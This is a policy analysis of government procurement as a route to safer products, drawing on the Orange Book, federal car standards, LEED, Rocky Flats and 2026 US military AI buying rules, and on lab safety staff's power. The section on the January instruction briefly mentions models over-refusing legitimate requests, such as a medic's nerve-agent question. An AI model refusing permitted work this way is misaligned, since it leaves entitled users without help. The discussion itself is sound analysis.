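The Orange Book graded systems by their security features and by "assurance", the strength of the evidence that those features worked. Class D meant minimal protection. In the C classes, users decided who could see their files, and C2 also required the system to record what each user did. In the B classes, the system labeled information by its classification and kept it from people without clearance, even if the file's owner wanted to share it. Class A1 added a mathematical proof that the system's design matched its security policy.

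*The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) describes how the evaluations worked in practice. Lipner had reviewed the criteria and later managed a high-assurance project at the large computer maker Digital Equipment, so he was writing partly about his own decisions. A center inside the National Security Agency ran the evaluations, using government staff and experts from federally funded research organizations. A product that fell short received a lower rating. IBM expected a C2 for its RACF security software but got a C1 in 1984, apparently because the software did not stop new files from exposing deleted data.

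Agencies could still buy a product with a low rating or none. Some asked for strong security when they invited bids, then waived or weakened the requirement. High-assurance systems took years to build and evaluate, so by the time they were ready they cost more and did less than ordinary ones. Customers chose the ordinary ones, leaving each secure system with fewer sales to cover its costs.

Suppliers had invested because they expected a market. The Orange Book's designers thought companies would start with C2, add the classification labels needed for B1, then move up as demand grew. In 1981, Digital began planning an A1 security kernel, the small core of software that enforces the security rules, for its VAX computers. It had a prototype by 1984 but did not start full testing with outside users until late 1989. By then the hardware was slow and expensive compared with newer VAX machines,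 and many customers were replacing shared computers with individual workstations. The system also did not support Ethernet networking, and export controls would have blocked many foreign sales.

Digital cancelled the kernel in 1990 without selling it. Lipner, who made the decision, says the market was too small, although some of his colleagues thought there were enough potential users. Honeywell brought an A1 system, SCOMP, to market but sold fewer than 30 of the original version and never broke even.

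According to Lipner's figures, evaluators completed 76 evaluations between 1984 and 1998, only 15 of them at B2 or above. Lower classes such as C2 were more successful. In 1987 the government told agencies to use C2 systems for national-security information, under the slogan "C2 by '92". Most major vendors then had their standard operating systems evaluated, so agencies could hardly avoid buying a C2 product. Lipner thinks the Orange Book may have led vendors to add basic security controls, but he is unsure whether they would have done so anyway.

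There is little sign that the evaluations stopped attacks. When researchers began publishing flaws in commercial software in the late 1990s, evaluated products proved no harder to attack than others. By then an international scheme with similar methods was replacing the Orange Book. In 2014 the scheme's US branch concluded that broad evaluations of operating systems did not improve security enough to justify their cost.

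Paperwork was part of the problem. Evaluators demanded design documents even for products in the lower classes, and vendors hired people to write them for the evaluators rather than for their own engineers. A SUBSAFE weld record is more useful because it describes a test on the part that will go to sea.

### Cars and green buildings

In 1956 Ford advertised a car on its safety features. It sold badly, and the industry dropped safety from its sales pitches, according to the Federal Highway Administration. Congress later used the government's own fleet to create some demand. *Public Law 88-515* (1964) required passenger vehicles bought for federal use to meet safety standards. Under the version now in the U.S. Code's *Safety Standards for Motor Vehicles*, the government may buy only cars that have the safety devices the General Services Administration (GSA) requires. GSA's list for 1967 models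 had 17 items, including padded dashboards and steering columns designed to absorb an impact.

GSA both set the standards and bought the cars, whereas the Navy separated safety from purchasing. A manufacturer that ignored GSA's list would lose its federal sales, but federal purchases made up at most about 1 percent of the American market. The list mattered more as a model for regulation. The trade magazine Automotive Fleet, in *Looking Ahead to Safety Action*, predicted that GSA's requirements would become the industry's minimum and a basis for new laws.

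In August 1966 the House passed its vehicle safety bill by 371 to 0, and President Johnson signed the final law in September, according to a history from the University of Delaware. That law, *Public Law 89-563* (1966), led to standards for every new car. The first standards took effect in January 1968 and borrowed heavily from GSA's list. Ralph Nader's campaign and public anger over road deaths did more than federal buying to get the law passed. Because the national standards followed so quickly, nobody can say how many lives federal buying saved by itself.

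The 1966 law let the government demand more than the national minimum for its own vehicles, but GSA did not keep doing so. In 1970 the National Transportation Safety Board urged it to start setting advanced standards again. Money was one obstacle, because a fixed price limit makes it hard to buy extra safety equipment. *Whither are we going?* (Walberg, 1968) reports that a GSA official told a Senate subcommittee that the main problem in buying cars was a legal limit of $1,500 for a new sedan.

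GSA tried again in the mid-1980s by ordering about 5,000 Ford Tempos with driver's airbags, when few new cars had them. The order guaranteed Ford some sales and gave it experience with airbags on the road, but 5,000 cars were too few to show a fall in deaths. Regulation again had a much wider effect. A 1984 federal rule pushed manufacturers toward airbags or automatic seat belts, and in 1991 Congress required airbags in all new cars, to be phased in by the late 1990s.

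Neither car program had a good comparison group, but *Government Green Procurement Spillovers* (Simcoe and Toffel, 2014) did. The paper studied cities that required their own new buildings to meet an environmental standard, usually LEED, which the nonprofit US Green Building Council administers. These rules did not apply to private developers, so any change in what they built would be a spillover from public buying.

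Using data from 2001 to 2008, Simcoe and Toffel matched 26 California cities that had adopted such a rule with 180 that had not, based on population and the share of registered cars that were Toyota Priuses, a rough measure of environmental attitudes. Private developers in the adopting cities registered about 2.1 more LEED projects for each year the rule had been in force. The researchers describe this as a 30 percent increase, relative to an average total of 7.4 registrations over the whole period. In neighboring cities without a rule of their own, the increase was 12 percent.

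The number of architects, contractors and other professionals with LEED accreditation also grew. Simcoe and Toffel think that developers had been waiting for local firms to learn the standard while those firms waited for customers, and that the city's guaranteed demand gave the firms a reason to learn it.

Simcoe and Toffel's result is weaker when they compare each city before and after its rule. The increase in private projects is no longer statistically significant in the adopting cities, though it is significant in neighboring cities. A registration records only a developer's plan to build to the standard, so it does not show that the building used less energy. Simcoe and Toffel warn against applying their findings where government is a small buyer, customers gain little directly, or the technology is already mature. In construction, government was a big customer, and owners could charge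 higher rents for certified buildings.

### Nuclear weapons plants

The government owned its nuclear weapons plants and was their only customer. Private companies ran the plants for the Atomic Energy Commission and, from 1977, the Energy Department. At Rocky Flats, near Denver, Dow Chemical and later Rockwell International made plutonium cores for warheads. The government mainly required them to deliver enough cores on schedule. The agency that set production targets also oversaw nuclear safety, and the agencies that regulated civilian reactors and ordinary workplaces had little authority there.

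Secrecy made that arrangement more dangerous. When a fire in 1957 released plutonium, officials did not warn people living nearby. After another fire in 1969, independent scientists found plutonium in soil outside the plant, and the public began to learn how far the contamination had spread. Until then, neighbors and state officials had not known enough to demand changes.

The contractors also had little money at risk. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the government agreed to cover public claims against them from a nuclear accident, and their contracts reimbursed most of their operating costs. In 1989 Congress's auditors found that the performance fees the Energy Department paid Rockwell did not adequately reflect safety and environmental problems at Rocky Flats.

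For decades the contractors faced few consequences. In June 1989 FBI agents raided Rocky Flats, and in 1992 Rockwell pleaded guilty to environmental crimes and paid an $18.5 million fine. The cleanup cost the government about $7 billion. Dow and Rockwell settled a lawsuit by nearby landowners for $375 million in 2016 and expected the Energy Department to reimburse them.

There was a reasonable case for indemnity, since few companies would have run a plutonium plant without it. But the government could have protected them from ruin while making them pay for careless work. In 1988 Congress gave the Energy Department power to fine contractors for breaking nuclear safety rules. Congress also created an independent board to review the plants, but the board could only make recommendations.

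### Conditions for success

| Case | Did the buyer refuse unsafe products? | Was there an independent check? | Was there enough demand? | Did the buyer bear the cost of failure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submarines | Yes | Yes, with a fully independent safety office from 1985 | Yes | Yes |
| High-assurance computers | Often not | Yes | No | Partly |
| Federal cars | Yes | No | No | Partly |
| Green buildings | Yes, for the city's own | Yes, by a nonprofit | Yes, with private buyers | Partly, through energy bills |
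| Weapons plants | No | Not until 1988 | Yes | Not at first |

These cases suggest that, to make products safer, a government buyer has to refuse those that fail, even when this causes delay, and that it is more likely to do so if the people who check the product are not responsible for its schedule. They also suggest that suppliers need enough demand, from the government or from private customers who want the same thing, to recover the cost of complying. Digital did not have enough demand from either.

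A government buyer can always waive its own safety rules, so it matters whether a failure would endanger its own people. Sullivan says that designers and senior managers from the Navy and its contractors routinely go along on a submarine's sea trials. That gives them a strong reason to demand any missing weld record. At Rocky Flats, much of the danger fell on workers and neighbors who had no say in the contract. The Navy kept secrets too, but its safety officials could see the evidence and stop the work.

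Five cases cannot prove that all four conditions are necessary. LEED spread even though cities probably lost little when a building performed badly. But developers had their own reasons to want the certificate, whereas suppliers of submarines or secure computers needed a demanding customer.

### How AI models differ

A tested weld stays much the same until someone works on it or it wears out, but a language model can respond well to one prompt and badly to a slightly different one. Evaluators can test only a small sample of the prompts that users will write. Even honest records of those tests are a much weaker guide to future behavior than a pressure test is for a pipe. The Pentagon also cannot easily limit certification to a few critical parts, as SUBSAFE does, because the same model may both summarize reports and rank targets.

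AI models also change much faster than the systems the Orange Book covered. Digital's kernel took eight years to reach full outside testing, while frontier labs replace their models within months. A slow evaluation would leave the military using old models or push officials to waive the test. The Pentagon could instead audit labs' procedures, as SUBSAFE does with contractors, checking how a lab tests each model, who can delay a release and whether known failures get fixed. This would give the lab's safety staff a customer requirement to cite.

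The labs' finances look more like Digital's than a shipyard's. They depend so little on military sales that an expensive requirement only the Pentagon wants may not be worth meeting. A requirement that banks and hospitals also value could spread, as LEED did. The Pentagon can choose among several labs, an advantage the Navy lacked, but this helps only if at least one of their models meets the standard.

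The biggest difference is in who gets hurt. The military suffers if a model gives troops bad information, but not if the model helps officials monitor Americans, who are then in much the same position as the neighbors of Rocky Flats. It also doesn't suffer if a civilian customer uses a lab's commercial model to plan a biological attack. Military buying standards can therefore make models more dependable for soldiers while doing little for everyone else, who would still need a law to protect them.

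## What do US military buying rules require of AI models today?

As of November 2026, the Pentagon's main AI buying rules require suppliers to accept any lawful use of their models, keep the models up to date, and provide documents on the models' truthfulness and political neutrality. Suppliers do not have to prove that a language model is reliable enough for a particular job, unless the model is part of an autonomous weapon. A Senate committee has drafted stricter requirements for weapons and military AI, but they are not law.

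| Rule | Status in November 2026 | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 AI strategy | In force | Removes suppliers' usage limits and rewards speed |
| GSA's AI clause | In force for GSA purchases | Protects government data and requires notice of weaker safeguards |
| "Unbiased AI" templates | Issued October 20 | Require documents on truthfulness and neutrality |
| Directive 3000.09 | In force, last revised in 2023 | Requires testing and senior review of autonomous weapons |
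| Fiscal 2026 NDAA, sections 1513 and 1533 | Law, with deadlines into 2028 | Protect models from theft and tampering, and create a common way to assess them |
| Senate committee's fiscal 2027 text | Not law | Would require human supervision, a way to stop a weapon, testing and incident records |

### The January 2026 instruction

In his AI strategy memo of January 9, Hegseth gave the Department of War's acquisition chief 180 days, until July 8, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every department contract for AI services (Department of War, 2026). The Pentagon had not published that language when lawyers first analyzed the memo, according to the legal site LexBlog. The wording can vary in practice, as OpenAI's amended contract shows.

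The instruction permits military uses that a supplier's usage policy might prohibit. It doesn't show that the model performs those tasks well, and it doesn't remove trained refusals. Hegseth addressed some refusals separately by barring models whose ideological "tuning" interferes with truthful answers. A different problem arises when a model refuses a medic's question about nerve agents because it resembles a request to make one, and only testing and retraining would fix that.

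Hegseth made two things a "primary procurement criterion" for AI models: the supplier's ability to get its latest model to the military within 30 days of public release, and objectivity. The Pentagon's AI office had 90 days to write benchmarks for objectivity. Hegseth did not give reliability or resistance to attack the same status.

He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means how closely a system's behavior matches what people intend. He listed test and evaluation among the "blockers" to eliminate, and he created a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute.

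Some of those barriers should be removed. For example, Hegseth wanted one part of the department to accept another's security authorization, which would spare suppliers from repeating the same checks. But the board could also waive a useful test because it was slow. In the Navy's submarine program, by contrast, the manager responsible for the schedule cannot waive a safety requirement. The Pentagon could waive any AI safety test that exists only as its own policy, while a test that Congress writes into law would be harder to remove.

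### The GSA clause

The General Services Administration (GSA) started close to the Pentagon's position and then retreated. LexBlog reported that its first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have prohibited contractors from refusing to produce an output under their own discretionary policies. That went further than Hegseth's instruction because it covered refusals as well as permitted uses. The draft also gave the government a license to use a contractor's system "for any lawful Government purpose". Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reports that GSA had pulled back from that license by June.

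GSA issued the final clause on September 28, and it took effect on October 19. It is a "class deviation", a policy that departs from the agency's published regulations and lasts until GSA withdraws it or completes a formal rule. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* describes three provisions that matter for safety:

- The government may run automated assessments of a model for safety, bias and truthfulness.
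- It may suspend use of the model at any time.
- The contractor must report within seven days any change that materially reduces the model's safety guardrails or makes its answers less truthful.

This is the closest current buying rules come to a general safety requirement for language models. But the clause sets no minimum level of safety, so a supplier that started with weak guardrails would have little to report. The value of the assessments also depends on how GSA uses the results. In its first draft, GSA reserved the right to keep its testing methods secret, according to Subject to Inquiry's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements* (2026). If a lab's engineers can't reproduce a failed test, they can do little about it.

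Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) explains that the clause covers only GSA purchases in which government data goes into the model or comes out of it. The clause might apply when the Pentagon buys through a GSA contract, but not when it negotiates its own agreement, as it did with the four labs in 2025. A supplier covered by both sets of rules would have to give notice of a new model by the day of its release, because GSA generally requires 30 days' notice before a contractor replaces a model and Hegseth wants the new model in use within 30 days of its release.

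GSA changed its draft after two rounds of public comment, including more than 75 comments over the summer. Hegseth set the Pentagon's position in an internal memo. Companies could object to GSA's draft alongside competitors and trade groups, but Anthropic had to object to the Pentagon's terms largely alone, first in a private negotiation and then in public.

### The October 2026 "unbiased AI" templates

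President Trump's July 2025 order on "woke AI" set two principles for language models that federal agencies buy. Models must be truthful, which includes admitting uncertainty, and they must not manipulate answers to favor an ideology. The White House budget office turned the order into purchasing instructions in December 2025. The Pentagon followed on October 20, 2026, with a memo from John Tenaglia, who oversees its contracting policy.

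*Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes Tenaglia's three templates. The office that wants the model uses one to select the documents it needs. The other two provide standard text for the invitation to bid and for the contract. Compliance with the principles is mandatory, but each part of the department may adapt the wording to the risk of the purchase.

The list of documents comes from the budget office's instructions, which its director set out in Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*. Agencies must ask a vendor for:

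- its acceptable use policy
- a model, system or data card, which usually summarizes training, known risks and test scores
- tutorials or guides for users
- a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles

For some uses, an agency may also ask how the developer trained the model, what its safety filters block, how it scored on tests for bias, and whether the developer changed it to comply with foreign regulations.

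The frontier labs already publish much of the basic material, so the templates give them little reason to do new safety work. An integrator that builds another company's model into its software has a harder task because it depends on the lab for the information. The Pentagon also asks for a supplier's acceptable use policy, although under Hegseth's January memo its contracts are supposed to override any part of that policy that limits lawful military use. Officials could use the policy to identify the restrictions they want to override.

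If an output seems to violate the principles, the Pentagon can send the contractor a written notice, and the contractor has 15 business days to respond, MeriTalk reports. The contract should treat these duties as "material", meaning important enough to affect payment and eligibility. If the contractor refuses to correct a violation, the Pentagon can terminate the contract for default. A company that makes the correction should therefore keep its contract.

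The rules' main weakness is that nobody has defined a biased answer. EPIC and its allies called similar wording in GSA's draft technically infeasible, poorly defined and open to political misuse. GSA then removed most of that wording, but the Pentagon's templates kept the principles. Lyskawa (2026) reports that officials could apply the Pentagon's broad language unevenly. For example, if a planner asked a model whether a proposed strike was lawful and got an answer advising against it, an official who wanted the strike might report the answer as ideological.

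The truthfulness principle is more useful, because an analyst is safer with a model that flags conflicts between its sources than with one that confidently gives the wrong location. This part of the policy could improve reliability if the Pentagon measured it.

### Could the templates carry safety requirements?

A Pentagon program office could use much of the same procedure for safety without a new law. Vought's instructions allow agencies to consider the documents more broadly when they compare bids, provided the invitation to bid lists the relevant factors. Tenaglia's guidance lets officials tailor the contract. An office buying a model to summarize intelligence could ask the vendor how often the model invents sources, require notice when an update makes it worse, and treat a false test report as a breach of contract.

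The office would need a measurable definition of failure. For a model that identifies vehicles in photographs, the contract could set a maximum error rate on images the Pentagon had never shown the supplier. The office would also need its own testers or an independent laboratory, because a system card is the developer's account of its own product.

Fifteen business days is too long if a model is giving troops bad information. A safety contract would need something like GSA's right to suspend a model immediately, together with a backup that users had already tested. Without the backup, a commander might keep using a faulty model because nothing else was available.

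The policy's biggest gap is its exemption for national security systems, which include those used for intelligence, command and weapons. Vought only encouraged agencies to apply the principles to these systems. Agencies must therefore apply the requirements to a chatbot that drafts office emails, but need not apply them to a targeting system such as Maven, where a mistake can kill people. Vought also exempted models that agencies obtain under a free open-source license, but told agencies to review them before use. His instructions expire in December 2027 unless the budget office extends them.

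### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires realistic testing and designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review most fully autonomous weapons before development and again before the military fields them. The deputy secretary can waive this review if the military need is urgent.

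The Pentagon has never clearly defined "appropriate levels". Suppose a commander sends 50 drones into an area for six hours with orders to attack any artillery they find. The commander has exercised judgment by choosing the area, the time limit and the kind of target, but no one has looked at each target and decided whether to attack it. The directive doesn't say whether the commander's judgment is enough, how many weapons one operator may supervise, or how long a person needs to consider a target.

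This flexibility exists because a ship's crew may have seconds to stop an incoming missile, while officers planning a strike on a building may have days. A rule that suited one would be dangerous or useless for the other. But the Pentagon could define several levels for different situations, and the current wording lets it decide afterward that whatever level it used was appropriate.

The directive covers weapons, so it has little effect on most of what the frontier labs sell, including support for choosing targets. If an officer approved a hundred of a model's suggested targets in an hour without checking them, the directive's review of autonomous weapons would not catch this.

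### What Congress has ordered and proposed

Section 1513 of the fiscal 2026 National Defense Authorization Act, which became law in December 2025, directs the Pentagon to develop security requirements for AI systems and put them into contracts. The requirements concern dangers such as theft of a model, tampering with its training data, and sabotage by a company's own staff. Preventing theft could also protect the public, since a thief could remove a stolen model's safeguards.

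Section 1533 is closer to a general safety standard. It requires the Pentagon to create a team that will write a common method for assessing AI models, including their performance, security and ethical use. The team was due by June 2026, the method is due by June 2027, and the Pentagon has until January 2028 to assess its major systems. For now, each buying office has a lot of freedom to decide how much evidence to require.

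The Senate Armed Services Committee went further in its fiscal 2027 bill, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The committee kept the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but added requirements. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene, shut it down, and take manual control. The system would have to send them enough information to monitor it, and it would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets.

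For the 50 drones, this would mean that someone could watch them and call them off, but it would not settle whether a person must approve each attack. The designers would also have to plan for jamming, since an operator cannot stop a drone that no longer receives signals. They might program the drones to stop attacking when they lose contact, but an enemy could then easily disable them by jamming their signals.

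Recording a system's "logic" would be especially hard with a language model, because the model's explanation of why it chose a target may not match the process that produced the choice. If the Pentagon applied the requirement strictly, it might have to keep language models out of target selection until researchers could explain them better. Accepting a log of prompts and answers would make the requirement much easier to meet, but the record would be much less informative.

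The committee's text would also require tests in realistic conditions against enemies who adapt, and a repository of failures, unintended behavior and near misses. This could help safety staff at the labs, whose own tests cannot reproduce everything that happens in the field, but only if the Pentagon shared the relevant records with suppliers.

The text would bar AI and autonomy from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It would allow AI to help choose nuclear targets, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed banning in a separate bill. It is also less specific about domestic surveillance than other Democratic proposals. The committee still urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of military AI.

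Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, found the House bill's general approach to purchasing friendlier to industry and the Senate's more rigid. Section 803 of the House bill would limit which contract clauses apply to commercial products, which could make it harder to add a safety clause if the Pentagon bought a language model as a commercial product. A final bill could therefore tighten the rules for autonomous weapons while loosening them for ordinary language models.

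Neither version had become law by November 17, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). The House passed its bill by 216 to 212 in July. The Senate failed to start debate on its version that month, and staff from the two committees have been negotiating a compromise. Congress may vote on the compromise in December, but both bills expire on January 3, 2027, when the new Democratic majorities take over.

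That deadline threatens the Senate's AI provisions less than it might seem. They largely follow a bill by two Democratic senators, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and Reed is in line to chair the Armed Services Committee in January. Republicans on the committee accepted the text this year, which should help, because Democrats will not have the 60 votes usually needed to end debate in the Senate. Adam Smith, the likely chair of the House committee, has also promised to examine contracts awarded to private companies. But starting again would probably keep the new requirements from becoming law for most of 2027.

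### Who would do the testing?

The Senate text would make the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office independently oversees how the armed services test major weapons, responsible for making sure these systems work. The Arms Control Association reports that the administration has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds. Hegseth had already halved its staff in 2025, to 46 people.

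The proposed cut had not taken effect by mid-November. Congress had not passed a full-year defense budget, and a temporary law was keeping spending at 2026 levels until December 11. The armed services have their own testers, who would continue working without the office. But those testers work for the same organizations that want the equipment, which is why Congress created an independent office.

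Testing needs will probably grow quickly. A Senate spending bill includes $6.2 billion for drones and defenses against them, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. The administration asked through a separate bill for another $53.6 billion to expand drone production. Language models also add to the work, because each update can change how a model behaves and Hegseth wants updates within 30 days. Even a well-staffed office could not repeat a full battlefield test every month. It could automate routine checks and save human testers for new uses and serious failures, but people would still have to design the checks and investigate the results.

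The Pentagon has also suspended the next phase of its cybersecurity certification program, Inside Government Contracts reports. That phase was due to require many contractors to hire independent assessors instead of assessing themselves.

Compared with older cases of government buying, the current rules are weakest on rejecting faulty products and on independent checks. The Pentagon can reject a model that fails a test, but Hegseth has told officials to treat testing as a possible obstacle and has given a board the power to waive it. The Senate's weapons rules would at least be easier to enforce than rules against surveillance, because the Pentagon's troops suffer when a weapon fails.

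### The case for fewer requirements

Hegseth's best argument is that delay also harms people. A new model may make fewer mistakes than the one troops already use, so a six-month test could leave them with the worse model for six months. The Orange Book evaluations caused a similar delay in the 1980s, when some secure computers were out of date before they reached customers.

But this is a better argument for matching the test to the use than for testing less. A short automated check may be enough for a model that formats documents. The same model should get a longer test before it recommends targets, and the Pentagon can keep using the older model for that job until then.

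Requirements can also reduce competition, because a small supplier without a large company's compliance department may decide that a military contract isn't worth the paperwork. Lyskawa reports that the October guidance could deter smaller and nontraditional contractors. The contractors' trade group PSC (2026) asked GSA to lighten its clause and phase it in. Congress had similar concerns. Section 1826 of the fiscal 2026 NDAA exempted nontraditional contractors from several accounting and pricing rules, according to LexBlog.

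The Pentagon could protect small companies by putting most of the burden on the labs that train the models. Bruce Andrews of Nvidia argued during GSA's consultation that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship". That makes sense for protecting government records, because the company holding them can leak them. But much of the evidence about a model's reliability comes from the developer's training and tests, so a small integrator could pass on the lab's results and test only what it had added.

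The October templates also weaken the Pentagon's case against safety paperwork, because they already make suppliers provide documents, answer complaints and risk termination over political bias. The Pentagon could replace some of those requests with requests for evidence of reliability without necessarily adding to the total burden.

Cost is a more serious objection, because the frontier labs could refuse contracts with expensive requirements. The Pentagon could most easily get error rates on common tasks and quick notice when an update makes a model less reliable, since civilian customers want those too. It would probably have to pay for any combat-specific tests itself.

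## What power do safety staff have in a company that sells to the military?

Safety staff at the frontier labs have shown little power over military sales so far. They can threaten to quit and take their scarce skills elsewhere, they can protest in public, and some may have formal authority over whether a model ships. Protest worked at Google in 2018, when the company let a Pentagon contract lapse. But in April 2026, Google signed a classified agreement hours after more than 600 employees asked it not to. A military buyer could add to safety staff's formal authority by refusing any model without test evidence, but the contract terms OpenAI has published don't clearly require such evidence.

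### What employee protests achieved

In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against the company's work on Project Maven, the drone-footage program, and several resigned, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* (2026). Google declined to renew the contract and adopted principles that ruled out weapons work until 2025. Amazon and Microsoft took over the work for the Pentagon, Nolan (2026) reports in *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*.

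In 2024, Google dismissed dozens of staff who had spoken out against Project Nimbus, its cloud contract with the Israeli government, according to Engadget's *DeepMind workers urge Google to drop military contracts*. In May 2024, about 200 people at Google DeepMind, about 5 percent of the staff at the company's main AI laboratory, signed a letter asking the lab's leaders to deny military users access to its technology. One employee later said they had received "no meaningful response from leadership".

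In 2026, employees of rivals Google and OpenAI protested together in an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided". It had more than 200 signatures by February 27, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). An early count in The Decoder's *Google DeepMind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic-style red lines on Pentagon surveillance* gave 175 from Google and nearly 50 from OpenAI. In *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026), Alex Turner, who was an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, describes organizing a separate letter to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, and recruiting signatories for a court brief.

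| 2026 protest | Signatories | Request | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We Will Not Be Divided", from February | Nearly 900 Google and OpenAI employees by March 10 | Refuse to allow domestic mass surveillance and autonomous killing without human oversight | OpenAI signed with the Pentagon within about a day, and Google in April |
| Letter to Dean, February | More than 100 in press reports, about 250 by Turner's count | Put Anthropic's two limits on Gemini | Dean signed the court brief |
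| Court brief, March 9 | More than 30 Google and OpenAI employees, including Dean | Support Anthropic against the designation | A judge suspended the government's measures in March |
| Letter to Google's chief executive, April 27 | More than 600 Google employees | Reject all classified work | Google signed within hours |

These counts don't separate safety staff from other employees. News Ghana's *Hundreds of Google Staff Demand CEO Block Pentagon's Classified AI Access* reports that about two-fifths of those who signed the April letter worked at DeepMind and a similar share in Google's cloud business, so many of them probably had no role in evaluating models. The protests are therefore better evidence of the power of AI workers in general than of any special power of safety staff.

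The people who signed the court brief did so in a personal capacity. In *Why I Signed The Amicus Brief for Anthropic v Department of War*, Irpan (2026) accepted that the Pentagon could reject Anthropic's terms and end its contract, but thought the supply-chain-risk designation went much too far. Before signing, he considered whether it might harm his career, but expected little harm.

The brief may have had some effect in court. In her March injunction, Judge Lin noted that several outside briefs had warned of a chill on open discussion of AI safety. According to a New York Times report quoted by Turner, some Pentagon officials were already reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped Maven, and the signatures on the brief added to their fear that it might back out again. Google signed with the Pentagon about six weeks after that report. A record of employee protest can thus give the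 Pentagon a reason to prefer companies whose staff keep quiet, without improving the terms the protesters' employer accepts.

Google also had more at stake in 2026 than in 2018. OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had all agreed to similar contracts, according to Fortune (2026), and the government had punished Anthropic for refusing. Employees in 2018 wanted Google to give up one contract, while those in 2026 were asking it to risk retaliation against the rest of its business.

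Google's agreement lets the Pentagon use Gemini for "any lawful government purpose". It includes language against autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance without human oversight, but gives Google no right to "control or veto" lawful operational decisions. Turner says the restrictions use the words "should not", which he considers non-binding, and he thinks they are weaker than OpenAI's. He says Google never announced the deal internally and that he learned of it late at night from a group chat.

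### The threat to leave

Turner decided early on that Google would not care if a hundred ordinary research engineers quit. AI companies rely heavily on a few people who are very hard to replace, and he thought Dean, who helped lead the Gemini project, might have enough influence to stop the deal alone. In 2018, Dean had signed a pledge not to support lethal autonomous weapons.

Turner also thought that a group of senior employees would be easier to defeat than one determined person. If several threatened to resign together, Google could offer some of them large retention bonuses. Each of the others would then doubt that the rest were serious, and the group might fall apart.

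Turner wanted Dean to tell Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that he would resign if the company signed the contract. Turner believes Dean never made that threat, because otherwise the contract would contain at least some binding limits. This is a guess, since Dean may have objected in private and lost.

In August 2026 Dean left Google to found a startup with three colleagues. *Why I left Google DeepMind* quotes a press report that Pichai held several meetings to try to keep them. Turner was evidently right that Google badly wanted to keep Dean, but Dean's departure doesn't show whether a threat in April would have changed the contract. There is no public evidence that he left because of the Pentagon deal.

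Most safety staff have less of this power than Dean had. When a company loses the people who build its best models, competitors may overtake it, and by June the press was already asking whether Google could keep up after losing researchers (Kahn, 2026, *Defections from Google DeepMind prompt questions about Alphabet’s efforts*). A company that loses an evaluator can usually still release the next model on time, and may even release it sooner. The loss becomes expensive only if customers, insurers or the government want evidence that the evaluator knew how to produce.

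Few of the people known to have resigned over military work held safety jobs. Caitlin Kalinowski led hardware and robotics at OpenAI until she left in March. She said that surveillance without judicial oversight and killing without human authorization "deserved more deliberation than they got", according to Nolan. René Mayrhofer was a director of Android security at Google before he resigned. Turner, who left on June 9, had worked on AI safety. Research engineer Sofia Liguori and AI researcher Andreas Kirsch left DeepMind in October, according to Mint's *Google DeepMind Pentagon AI contract resignations*. Neither OpenAI nor Google is known to have changed a military contract because of a resignation.

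### How a contract could give evaluators a veto

Google's employees have repeatedly asked for formal authority instead of relying on protest. In the 2024 letter, DeepMind employees called for a new internal body to keep the lab's technology away from future military users. In 2026, employees campaigning for a union at DeepMind's UK offices asked for an independent ethics body and a right to refuse projects on moral grounds, according to Engadget's *Google’s Pentagon AI deal reportedly drove the DeepMind team to unionize*. Outlook Business' *DeepMind Workers Revolt Against Google’s Pentagon Partnership* (2026) reports that Google replied that the request for union recognition was at an early stage and that staff had not voted to unionize.

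Turner's proposal was the most detailed. He wrote 25 pages of contract language and rules for a review body that Google's chief scientist would appoint. The body would advise on contracts and could delay one by up to 10 days. The cloud business would get two of its seven seats. Managers could overrule the body, but a yearly report to all of Google's AI employees would disclose when they did. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, referred the proposal to two senior policy staff, who Turner says never gave him an assessment.

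A procurement standard could give safety staff formal authority that comes from outside the company. The contract would require test evidence before the Pentagon accepts a model, safety staff would produce that evidence, and a named evaluator would certify it. The current templates mostly request documents that the labs already publish, so an evaluator would have few grounds to withhold certification.

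Suppose a lab has agreed to deliver a new model on September 1. Army medics will use it to turn radio reports into requests for evacuation. The contract requires the model to be tested on 2,000 reports it has never seen and to get the location wrong in no more than 10. It also requires the head of evaluation to sign the results. On August 18 the evaluators find 31 wrong locations.

The product manager wants to ship the model anyway because it still makes fewer mistakes than the one the medics have. Under most internal rules, the chief executive could agree and overrule the evaluators. Here the Pentagon won't accept or pay for the model without the signature of the head of evaluation, who refuses to sign. The evaluators trace most of the errors to reports that describe a location by a nearby landmark. Engineers retrain the model, a second test on 2,000 new reports finds seven errors, and the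 lab delivers on September 22. The medics have to use the less accurate model for three more weeks, which is a real drawback, and the Army could have waived the signature requirement if it thought the delay more dangerous than the errors.

If the lab had delivered the model with a false certificate, the Pentagon could have ended the contract. The Justice Department could also have sued under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover up to three times its losses from a company that knowingly submits false claims for payment. Employees can also start such a case and receive a share of the money. The law would help an evaluator whose managers had altered the results, but not one who thought the agreed test was too easy.

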